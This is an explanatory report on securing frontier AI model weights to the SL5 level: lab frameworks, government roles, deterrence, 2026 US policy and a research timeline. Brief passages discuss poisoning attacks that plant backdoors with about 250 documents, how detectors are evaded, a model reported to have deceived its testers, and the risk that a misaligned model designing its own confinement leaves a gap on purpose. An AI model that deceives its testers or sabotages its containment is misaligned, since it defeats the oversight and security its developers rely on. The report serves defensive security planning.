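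OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires extra security during development for any model that has reached, or that the company expects to reach, its "Critical" level of dangerous capability, even if OpenAI never releases the model. *Closing the AI Security Gap* supports the principle but describes the details of the extra measures as vague or missing. These details became important in practice in August 2026, when Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

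The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended security in line with RAND's SL4, one level below SL5, for models that could fully automate the work of AI research teams. Google also acknowledged the problem of going first, saying that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other companies did something similar.

### Do today's models need SL5?

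A laboratory could reasonably argue that it doesn't need SL5 yet. Newer models soon overtake older ones, so a state that steals today's weights gains only a limited lead. Anthropic designed its present protections mainly for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, and a major state already employs experts in both. On this view, SL5 becomes necessary only when a model can automate AI research, because a thief could then use the stolen model to build better ones.

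Cyberattacks are the main difficulty for this view. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that the newest models may already rival some of the most sophisticated human attackers. On 2 December 2026, the NSA warned that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption, though a joint statement with other US officials said the risk was not immediate and widespread. A state that stole the model behind such a discovery might be able to reproduce the discovery.

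Automated research may also be close. In August, Anthropic judged that its models could not yet replace its research staff. One of its tests measures how many of the company's past technical problems a model can diagnose, and Anthropic thinks a model that could replace the staff would score about 85 per cent. Mythos Preview scored 54.8 per cent and Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent, according to Mowshowitz.

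Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could do the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. Its deadline for most of the ordinary security improvements on its list is 1 July 2027, and the goal of the draft standard is to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. If all these dates held, the models that most need SL5 would exist for at least a year without it. So even a laboratory that doesn't need SL5 today can't wait until it does to start building it.

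Model 2 would be a sensible place to begin. Anthropic has no plans to release it, so isolating it would cut off no paying customers. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends giving stronger protection first to the riskiest models that companies use only internally, starting at about SL4. Staff would still lose some of the convenience that makes such a model useful, and Anthropic's prototype is meant to measure how much. The company plans to start running models in isolated environments soon, which should give it a better measure than a prototype can.

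## What would governments have to provide?

Anthropic could isolate Model 2 with its own money and staff. But some parts of SL5 can't be bought, because a government decides who gets them. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a company can vet its people well enough without government help. Nevo thinks nobody is likely to build a highly secure AI data centre without US government support.

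### What a company can't buy

A company needs a government agency to sponsor it for security clearances, normally because the agency needs it for classified work. Officials then examine the company's owners, directors and foreign investors. Similarly, a government official accredits a SCIF, a secure facility for handling classified information, to serve a government purpose. The draft standard instead leaves accreditation to the laboratory's own security officer, who would be under pressure to approve a hall the company has already paid for.

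The NSA controls who may hold its Type 1 encryptors, and holders have to account for every device and key. Two commercial encryptors in a row are a respectable substitute, because US agencies protect some classified data that way. But the NSA oversees the agencies' installations, and a private laboratory would not have that oversight.

The US government has also declined to share some of its anti-tamper technology. Nevo wants agencies to license or release it, and the government to run test centres where specialists try to break into AI hardware. That might speed up work on tamper resistance for a secure weight module.

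Intelligence is the hardest of these to replace. Spy agencies can usually share the details of a threat only with people who have security clearances. These agencies also employ the only people who can attack a laboratory the way a foreign intelligence service would.

### Nevo's national sprint

Nevo proposed in 2025 that the White House's National Security Council and science policy office lead a two-to-three-year programme. It would develop the tools for SL5 without yet requiring anyone to use them. He argues that this wouldn't in itself slow AI development.

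| Task | Who would lead it |
|---|---|
| Better methods for auditing AI companies' software | NSA, with the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA |
| Safer and formally verified software | DARPA |
| Chips that resist physical attack | National Science Foundation and DARPA |
| Mapping the supply chain | Commerce Department |
| Screening methods for AI staff | CISA, with the Defense Department's vetting agency |
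| Intelligence on threats to AI companies | The intelligence agencies |
| Live attacks on important AI systems | NSA, US Cyber Command and CIA |
| Secure data centres | Defense Department or Energy Department |

The live attacks would take place every quarter. Testers would use zero-days, break-ins and deception, sometimes starting with an employee's credentials, and the owners would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly. The attacks would provide the evidence that SL5 most lacks, but only slowly. If the testers failed in all 12 attacks over three years, their chance of success in any one attack could still be as high as 22 per cent, because even at that rate they would fail 12 times in a row about one time in 20. The exercises would also be far shorter than a real operation, which could last for years.

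The data centres would come in stages, starting with a feasibility study. The government would then pay for small pilot sites that run models but don't pretrain them. Besides testing the technology, these sites could host sensitive government work and, in an emergency, house models that turn out after training to need protection. Moving a model there wouldn't help if someone had already copied it, so this is a weak substitute for training it securely.

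Full-scale centres would follow and would cost tens of billions of dollars. An ordinary AI data centre costs around $50 billion per gigawatt, including chips, according to industry estimates, so tens of billions might pay for one or two large training sites. Several competing laboratories would probably have to share them.

### The national laboratory model

The government would own these centres and run them in partnership with companies. Nevo compares this arrangement to the Energy Department's national laboratories. At 16 of the 17 laboratories, the department owns the site, while a contractor such as a university or a group of companies employs the scientists and manages the work. The department issues its own clearances, and armed guards protect its nuclear sites. A company working under this arrangement could get most of the security it can't buy.

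The national laboratories work mainly for the government, whereas an AI company would bring in a model it hopes to sell. A contract would have to settle who owns weights trained on government machines, whether the government may use them, and which company gets the chips when two rivals want them.

Government ownership doesn't guarantee good security. In 2012, three peace activists reached a uranium building in Tennessee that the Energy Department owned and contractors ran and guarded. Inspectors later found that an important camera had been broken for about six months. A government that owned an AI centre would have to check the operator's work itself.

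### From shared warnings to state ownership

Thiergart and colleagues name information sharing, classified contracts and new laws as possible ways to improve vetting. State ownership would go further than any of them.

| Form of involvement | What it would solve | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Shared intelligence | Warnings about particular spies, suppliers and methods | Vetting, buildings and cost |
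| Classified contracts | Clearances, accredited rooms and certified encryptors for the contracted work | Commercial models, and most foreign researchers |
| New statutes | Legal power to vet staff, and equal rules for competitors | Who pays, and how to build what doesn't exist |
| State ownership | Funding, guards and direct access to government expertise | Control over the government itself |

Governments can most easily start by sharing intelligence. The experts in the 2026 agenda by Gekker and colleagues ranked information and incident sharing second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Classified contracts fit less well because they cover work for the government, which may have nothing to do with a laboratory's most valuable model.

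A statute could fix this mismatch. US law already treats nuclear weapons information as secret even when a private person produces it, but no equivalent law covers AI weights. A statute could also let laboratories use FBI checks, as nuclear power plants do. Requiring every laboratory to meet the same standard would address the competitive problem that keeps any one of them from going first, which neither shared intelligence nor a contract with a single company can do.

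The government could also buy part of an AI company. The Pentagon already takes stakes in private firms. Williams (2026) reports in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* that a Senate panel wants an oversight board for these stakes and regular briefings on them. A stake might give officials influence over a laboratory's security spending, but it wouldn't give employees security clearances.

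### Threatening consequences for theft

A government can also try to deter theft by making the consequences for the thief outweigh the gain. Participants in the workshop behind the 2026 agenda ranked a national deterrence strategy first for importance, though only 14 people took part. The strategy was not among the ten priorities they considered most cost-effective.

Gekker and colleagues propose a detailed, mostly classified plan for officials and a shorter public statement that leaves some doubt about the exact response. Possible responses include sanctions and diplomatic penalties. A 2024 presidential memorandum made threats to American AI a "top-tier intelligence priority", but no office is responsible for turning that priority into a deterrence policy. A foreign government may reasonably think it could steal a private company's weights without much risk.

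The difficulty of attribution makes the threat less credible. According to the agenda, the US government usually works out who carried out a major cyber operation, but has more trouble proving it in public without exposing its sources. Weight theft may not even reach the attribution stage, because the victim may never notice that someone has copied the weights.

Suppose a government values stolen weights at $20 billion and expects a 20 per cent chance that the victim will notice the theft, identify the thief and respond. The penalty would have to exceed $100 billion to make the theft a bad bet. If better monitoring raised that chance to 50 per cent, a penalty above $40 billion would be enough. These figures are invented, but they show why deterrence depends on a laboratory's own logs and alarms.

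Deterrence has a mixed record. The United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking companies in 2014, and the following year China agreed not to support cyber theft for commercial gain. Security firms saw fewer Chinese intrusions, although the decline had begun before the agreement, and by 2018 US officials were accusing China of breaking it. The agreement also did not cover ordinary espionage, so a state could say it stole a frontier model for military reasons, and the United States would find it awkward to object to spying in general.

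A public threat can also backfire, because calling certain models strategic assets shows rivals which ones to steal and suggests that their owners can't protect them.

### What governments had done by December 2026

US policy in 2026 was mostly voluntary. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), made it policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. It directed agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and let the NSA's director designate "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

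The order rules out using this process to create mandatory licences, and it sets no security standard for a laboratory's weights. The work it calls for depends on available funds, and it provides nothing like the tens of billions in Nevo's plan. In 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for private AI data centres, but this helps companies more with land and power than with security.

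Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that AI executives signed a safety accord with President Trump in September, while Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills. Trump then put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force". Stan (2026) writes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the force adopted a charter on 15 October that gives it until 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. One of its leaders is building a system for laboratories to report breaches, but no new laws or rules were discussed at its first meeting.

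Congress was considering several proposals. A House bill from July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A bipartisan Senate bill would have the Pentagon write reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Shutting down a dangerous model doesn't make its weights harder to steal, and contractors could still gain an advantage by ignoring the voluntary guidance.

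The intelligence agencies were more active. In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA publicly accused Chinese companies of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation, which means training an imitation on another model's answers (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). On 8 December the NSA said it was working with laboratories against foreign services that "are actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The NSA didn't say in the statement whether it shares classified warnings with the laboratories or tests their defences.

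The NSA may also introduce security clearances at the laboratories. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Reuters report that the agency was considering them for sensitive AI work on code-breaking, along with a right to see important findings first. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly paused such work at the NSA's request. The agency didn't say whether it had made that request, according to *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Clearing a few cryptographers would be much easier than clearing everyone near the weights, but it could give the agency and the laboratories some practice.

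Other governments have also stopped well short of SL5. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure. Signatories to its code of practice agree to plan for insiders and for outside attackers who don't work for a state, which is close to SL3. Britain's code for AI cybersecurity, published in January 2025, is voluntary. China has focused partly on people. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States.

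### Objections to state involvement

Many people fear that a government guarding the most powerful models would end up controlling them, because officials who decide who enters the building can also restrict who uses the model. Defenders of state involvement can answer that weak security also concentrates power, because it lets a government steal the model. A law could let the government inspect and guard a site while leaving the company, courts and legislature to limit how anyone uses the model. Such limits are easier to write before the government owns the data centre.

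Secrecy could also hide safety problems. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and describes this as something "like a secret regulatory regime". Lawmakers had already criticised an "ad-hoc" strategy in August, when the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*).

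Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since an account of how to break encryption would help attackers. But a government could classify guard schedules and still publish a report that a model deceived its testers, or at least show that report to independent auditors with clearances. Without such a rule, officials and companies could use security as an excuse to hide embarrassing results.

Some government agencies have lost their own secrets, and they may lose the laboratories' secrets too. Every copy of the weights that a government holds is another target, and a list of flaws from a quarterly test would be valuable to a spy. The government can reduce this risk by testing models and defences at the laboratory without taking a copy. It would still need to protect the testers' reports as carefully as the weights.

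Clearances would shut out many foreign researchers, and an American system would be awkward for allies. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London. Allied governments can recognise each other's clearances, but then each depends on the others' judgement. Klaus Fuchs, who spied on the wartime atomic bomb project, arrived with a British team that the Americans had relied on Britain to vet. It might be better to require clearances only for the few people who guard the weights or receive secret warnings, and to leave most researchers under private vetting.

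None of this protects a developer from its own government, which can use courts, export rules or force. In June 2026 a single licensing decision led Anthropic to suspend two models worldwide. Government help can also introduce backdoors, as happened with Crypto AG's encryption machines. A laboratory could pair a government-certified encryptor with a commercial one from another country, so that neither supplier could read the traffic alone. Splitting keys among custodians in several countries would also slow a government down. But the chips, the electricity and most of the staff would still be within its reach, so the developer would have to rely mainly on courts and legislatures.

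## What research must come first, and how long might it take?

Government money and legal powers could speed up much of this work, but they can't provide solutions that nobody knows how to build. Thiergart and colleagues list 17 open questions in the draft standard, three in the main text and 14 in an appendix. Seven need engineering, legal work or a decision, for which methods already exist. A trial could settle another seven. The last three are research problems with no known solution.

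### The 17 open questions

| Open question | What it needs | How to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Which TEMPEST zone a Red Zone belongs to | Known methods | Survey each site |
| How to isolate power, cooling and fire systems that Red Zones share | Known methods | Duplicate or filter them |
| How to keep a link working when an encryptor fails | Known methods | Install a spare pair |
| How to track screening when the laboratory adds a new type of data | Known methods | Write record-keeping software |
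| Whether suitable AI chips will arrive in time | Known methods | Sign contracts with chip makers early |
| How to screen foreigners and overseas staff to the same standard | Known methods | Legal work, agreements with allies |
| Whether a company can monitor staff in California and Illinois | Known methods | Legal advice or a new statute |
| Whether fused kernels or checks on task order suit training and research | A trial | Run real research under the restrictions |
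| Whether commercial encryptors are enough, or only the NSA's Type 1 | A trial | Have state-level testers attack both |
| Whether long-distance links can withstand a state | A trial | Attack a working link |
| How much signal the racks must block | A trial | Measure full racks |
| Whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building | A trial | Attack each arrangement |
| How low to set the limit on outgoing data | A trial | Measure what researchers need to take out |
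| Whether self-certification means anything | A trial | Have outsiders re-inspect certified sites |
| Whether anyone can reliably detect hostile data | New ideas | Unknown |
| How to certify a detector of hostile data | New ideas | Unknown |
| Whether private vetting is good enough | New ideas | Unknown |

Some of these placements are debatable. A trial can show that a long-distance link is weak, but it can't show that the link would withstand methods a state has kept secret. The NSA may already know more about this than it has published, since US agencies protect some classified data with two commercial encryptors in series.

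A trial is unlikely to show whether vetting works, because too few people would be vetted. If each of 30 custodians had a 1 per cent chance of working for a foreign service, there would be a 74 per cent chance that the group contained no spy, even if the vetting achieved nothing. A laboratory that found no spies would learn very little about its vetting. Government records would help, but governments also miss agents with clean histories.

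The list is incomplete. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) also asked whether a laboratory could keep running models for users at all under SL5, and how to monitor a model that behaves like a hostile insider. Thiergart thinks that nobody could contain a superintelligent model indefinitely, but that strong containment could gain time. Two problems from the hardware work also have no known solution: proving that an AI chip contains no backdoor, and stopping a rival from training an imitation on a model's answers.

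### Why nobody can reliably detect hostile data

In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues require laboratories to screen incoming data with detectors that the researchers know are inadequate. They say fully addressing the threat will take "breakthroughs in adversarial robustness", so they also tell laboratories to invest in research on better detectors.

An attacker who has a copy of the detector, or a similar one, can keep rewriting a document until it passes. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested ten published methods for detecting images altered to fool a classifier and got past all ten.

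A poisoned document may also look harmless, even to an expert. The damage can come from many documents together, and it may appear only after training, when the model's input contains a particular phrase. Formal proof doesn't help, because it requires an exact statement of the property to prove, and nobody has written an exact definition of a poisoned document.

The attacker may need very few documents to plant a backdoor. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute used about 250 documents to plant a simple one in models of several sizes, up to 13 billion parameters. In a training set of two billion documents, 250 is one in eight million. If the attacker inserted 25,000 poisoned documents, a detector that caught 99 per cent of them would still miss 250. If it also wrongly flagged one innocent document in a thousand, reviewers would have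 two million to read. At five minutes each, that would take one person about 90 years of full-time work.

A limit on outgoing data works without recognising the thief, because the weights are large. No similar limit works on incoming data, because a few small files can do the harm. A laboratory that only wants to prevent theft can build SL5 without solving this problem, because the outgoing limit applies even to a poisoned model, although a key could still leak. To prevent sabotage as well, it would have to solve the problem, restrict what its models can do on their own, or train them only on data from sources it trusts, which would probably make them less capable.

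### What the 2026 agenda ranks highest

The research agenda by Gekker and colleagues draws on more than 20 experts. Five of the 30 people invited gave initial interviews, which helped produce a list of 60 possible projects. At a workshop, 14 people (seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society) added ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Another seven estimated the effort each project would take, and Gekker and colleagues searched for existing work on each one.

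The researchers then converted the ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 and averaged them. They calculated cost-effectiveness as importance ÷ (effort × (existing efforts + 1)), so a project scores lower if it is difficult or if many people already work on it.

Three of the ten most important projects would supply technology for SL5. The table also includes attack-test specifications, which did not rank in the top ten for importance but ranked second for cost-effectiveness.

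| Project | Importance rank | Importance score | Disagreement (standard deviation, 1–5 scale) | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | 4 | 42.73 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Secure weight module | 8 | 35.54 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Formal verification | 9 | 35.20 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Specifications for top-tier attack tests | Outside the ten | 18.00 | 1.22 | 1.27 |

The exact order means little. If one of the 14 experts had rated a project 5 instead of 4, that project's score would have risen by more than six points, more than the gap between fifth place and ninth. The low cost-effectiveness scores are a poor reason to postpone the hardware. They show that one more project would add little for its effort, but a laboratory that wants SL5 for a public service needs the module however hard it is to build.

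The formal verification project is mainly about AI agents that might turn against their developers, but one of its suggestions fits SL5 closely. The suggestion is a network with a mathematical proof that no machine, program or agent can upload more than a set amount of data. Such a proof would show that the network enforces the draft's limit on outgoing data.

Some of the agenda's authors could profit from its advice. Gil Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo work for Irregular, which sells attack tests and security audits to AI laboratories and governments, and Lahav and Omer Nevo own part of it. Irregular's researchers also helped design the study. Everett Smith co-founded Watertight AI, whose tools for overseeing AI agents could benefit from the advice on formal verification. The paper discloses all this, and RAND had independent reviewers read the disclosure and check whether the method or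 recommendations favoured the companies.

That safeguard is reasonable, but it can't remove the influence of whoever drew up the list of projects. The claim that attack-test specifications are highly cost-effective deserves the most caution, because Irregular sells such tests. Gekker and Omer Nevo also contributed to the draft SL5 standard, so agreement between the two documents is not independent confirmation.

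### A timeline from January 2027

Thiergart and colleagues say the slowest items take years, but don't give a figure for each. The table combines estimates from earlier sections with rough figures for ordinary chip and data-centre projects, so its dates could easily be wrong by a year.

| Work | What must come first | Rough time | Finished, if it starts in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting staff | A list of posts, and a sponsor for any government clearance | 8 to 12 months | Late 2027 |
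| Proving a 3,000-line gate correct by hand | An exact specification | 1 to 2 years for five people | 2028 |
| New building | Decisions on shielding and layout (6 months) | 2½ years in all | Mid-2029 |
| AI chip with the missing protections | Agreed requirements (6 months) | 3½ years in all | Mid-2030 |
| Tamper resistance against states | A specification that doesn't exist yet | 18 months to 4 years | Mid-2028 to end of 2030 |
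| Attack tests and repairs | A finished site | 6 to 12 months | 2030 |

The task force wants SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029. On these estimates, a laboratory that started now could have the building by then, but not the chip. A chip maker has to include the security features before it finalises the design, and engineers are already working on most of the chips that will be available in 2029. The laboratory would have to use those chips and rely on guards, fused kernels and a small amount of verified software to make up for the missing protections. Testers would need to attack that combination before anyone could reasonably call it SL5.

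The task force has also lengthened its target time for switching SL5 on. In March 2025, when the Institute for Security and Technology hosted the project, the aim was one to three months from a laboratory's decision (IST's *Comments to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025)). A project page from the task force gives three to six months, and the draft standard gives six. Even six months is only enough to move the model, replace its keys and change how people work. The building, chips and vetted staff must already be in place, so a laboratory would have to pay for them years before it knew whether it needed them.

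### Is AI moving faster than the defences?

In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. The reviews reported in December 2026 placed Anthropic and OpenAI no higher than SL3. If both assessments were right, the two companies gained at most about one level in 18 months. At that rate they would reach SL5 at the end of 2029, but the last two levels are much harder than SL3.

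AI may reach the point that worries the task force well before then. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028, and Anthropic's figures suggest an earlier date. On Anthropic's test of diagnosing past technical problems, Model 2 scored eight points higher in August 2026 than Mythos Preview, which was introduced four months earlier. Model 2 was still 22 points below the level Anthropic associates with replacing its research staff. If scores kept rising by two points a month, a model would reach that level around July 2027. However, two results are a weak basis for a trend, and passing the test may not mean a model can do all of the research staff's work.

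A War on the Rocks commentary (2025) argued that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while AI advances in months. The SL5 Task Force thinks automated research will probably arrive before SL5 unless something changes.

### How much time could AI labour save?

AI would save the most time on proofs and other software, because a computer can check much of the work immediately. The verified gate might take months instead of years, though people would still have to write its specification.

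AI would save less time on chips. Engineers spend about two of the 3½ years in the timeline designing the chip and testing the design in simulation. If AI halved that, the chip would arrive in mid-2029, just within the task force's goal. Even if the design took no time, agreeing on the requirements, manufacturing the chip and testing it would still take 18 months. A serious mistake would mean sending a corrected design through the factory again.

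Similarly, AI can draft construction plans and permit applications, but it can't pour concrete or make large electrical transformers arrive sooner. Money and urgency may matter more. In 2024 xAI got a cluster of 100,000 GPUs running in 122 days by putting it in an existing factory. But that project didn't need thousands of shielded racks or a SCIF-standard enclosure, and rushing gives an intelligence service more chances to plant a worker or a compromised part.

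AI can compare an applicant's records quickly, but people must still interview the references, and the legal limits on private vetting would remain. AI could either help or hinder defenses against hostile data, since attackers can use the same models to write more effective poisoned data.

Letting a model design its own confinement is also risky, because a poisoned or misaligned model could leave a gap on purpose.

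### What a successful pilot would show

A small site that only runs finished models, as Nevo proposes, could settle several of the trial questions. Engineers could measure emissions from full racks and how much data users need to take out. But such a pilot would not show whether researchers can train and study models under these rules. A second pilot could test this by having researchers do real work on an openly available model, so that a successful break-in would not harm the laboratory.

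The attack tests need rules that the laboratory can't relax halfway through. Gekker and colleagues want specifications to state the number of testers and their expertise, time and budget. Because no commercial team matches an OC5 attacker, the testers should get a head start: an employee's login, access to the building, full knowledge of the design, and the kind of network access a zero-day might provide. As an example, Gekker and colleagues give the laboratory two weeks to fix urgent weaknesses and four weeks to fix other serious ones before the testers try again.

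The laboratory should also publish its definition of failure before the test starts. It could, for instance, fail the site if the testers took any key, copied more than 1 per cent of the weights or changed the model unnoticed within six months. Publishing this wouldn't reveal how the testers got in. The testers should not be people who designed the site or advised on it. Gekker and colleagues point to the US nuclear regulator, which stations at least two inspectors full-time at every operating reactor site. Permanent inspectors could notice staff propping a door open, which a test every few months would probably miss.

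The pilot must also measure how much the restrictions slow people down. Two similar teams could do the same research tasks, one inside the site and one outside. If the inside team worked at 80 per cent of normal speed, a year's research would take 15 months. Thiergart expects the strict compartments of government programmes to reduce AI companies' productivity too much, and doubts that top engineers would move to a remote site. Gekker and colleagues set a performance target for the secure weight module, but nobody has published a similar one for researchers' time.

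### Work already under way

Most existing projects, such as the mock data centres, Anthropic's prototype, the confidential computing partnerships and DARPA's Rust programme, cover only part of the problem. The SL5 Task Force planned to build prototypes for securing whole clusters and to propose research partnerships to government agencies.

No publicly known programme funds a complete secure weight module or the full-scale data centres in Nevo's plan. Thiergart suggests that governments could offer cheaper power, or exemptions from building regulations, to companies that reach a certain security level. These incentives might persuade a laboratory to build early, but someone would first have to settle the open questions about shielding and layout. That work would cost far less than a data centre.
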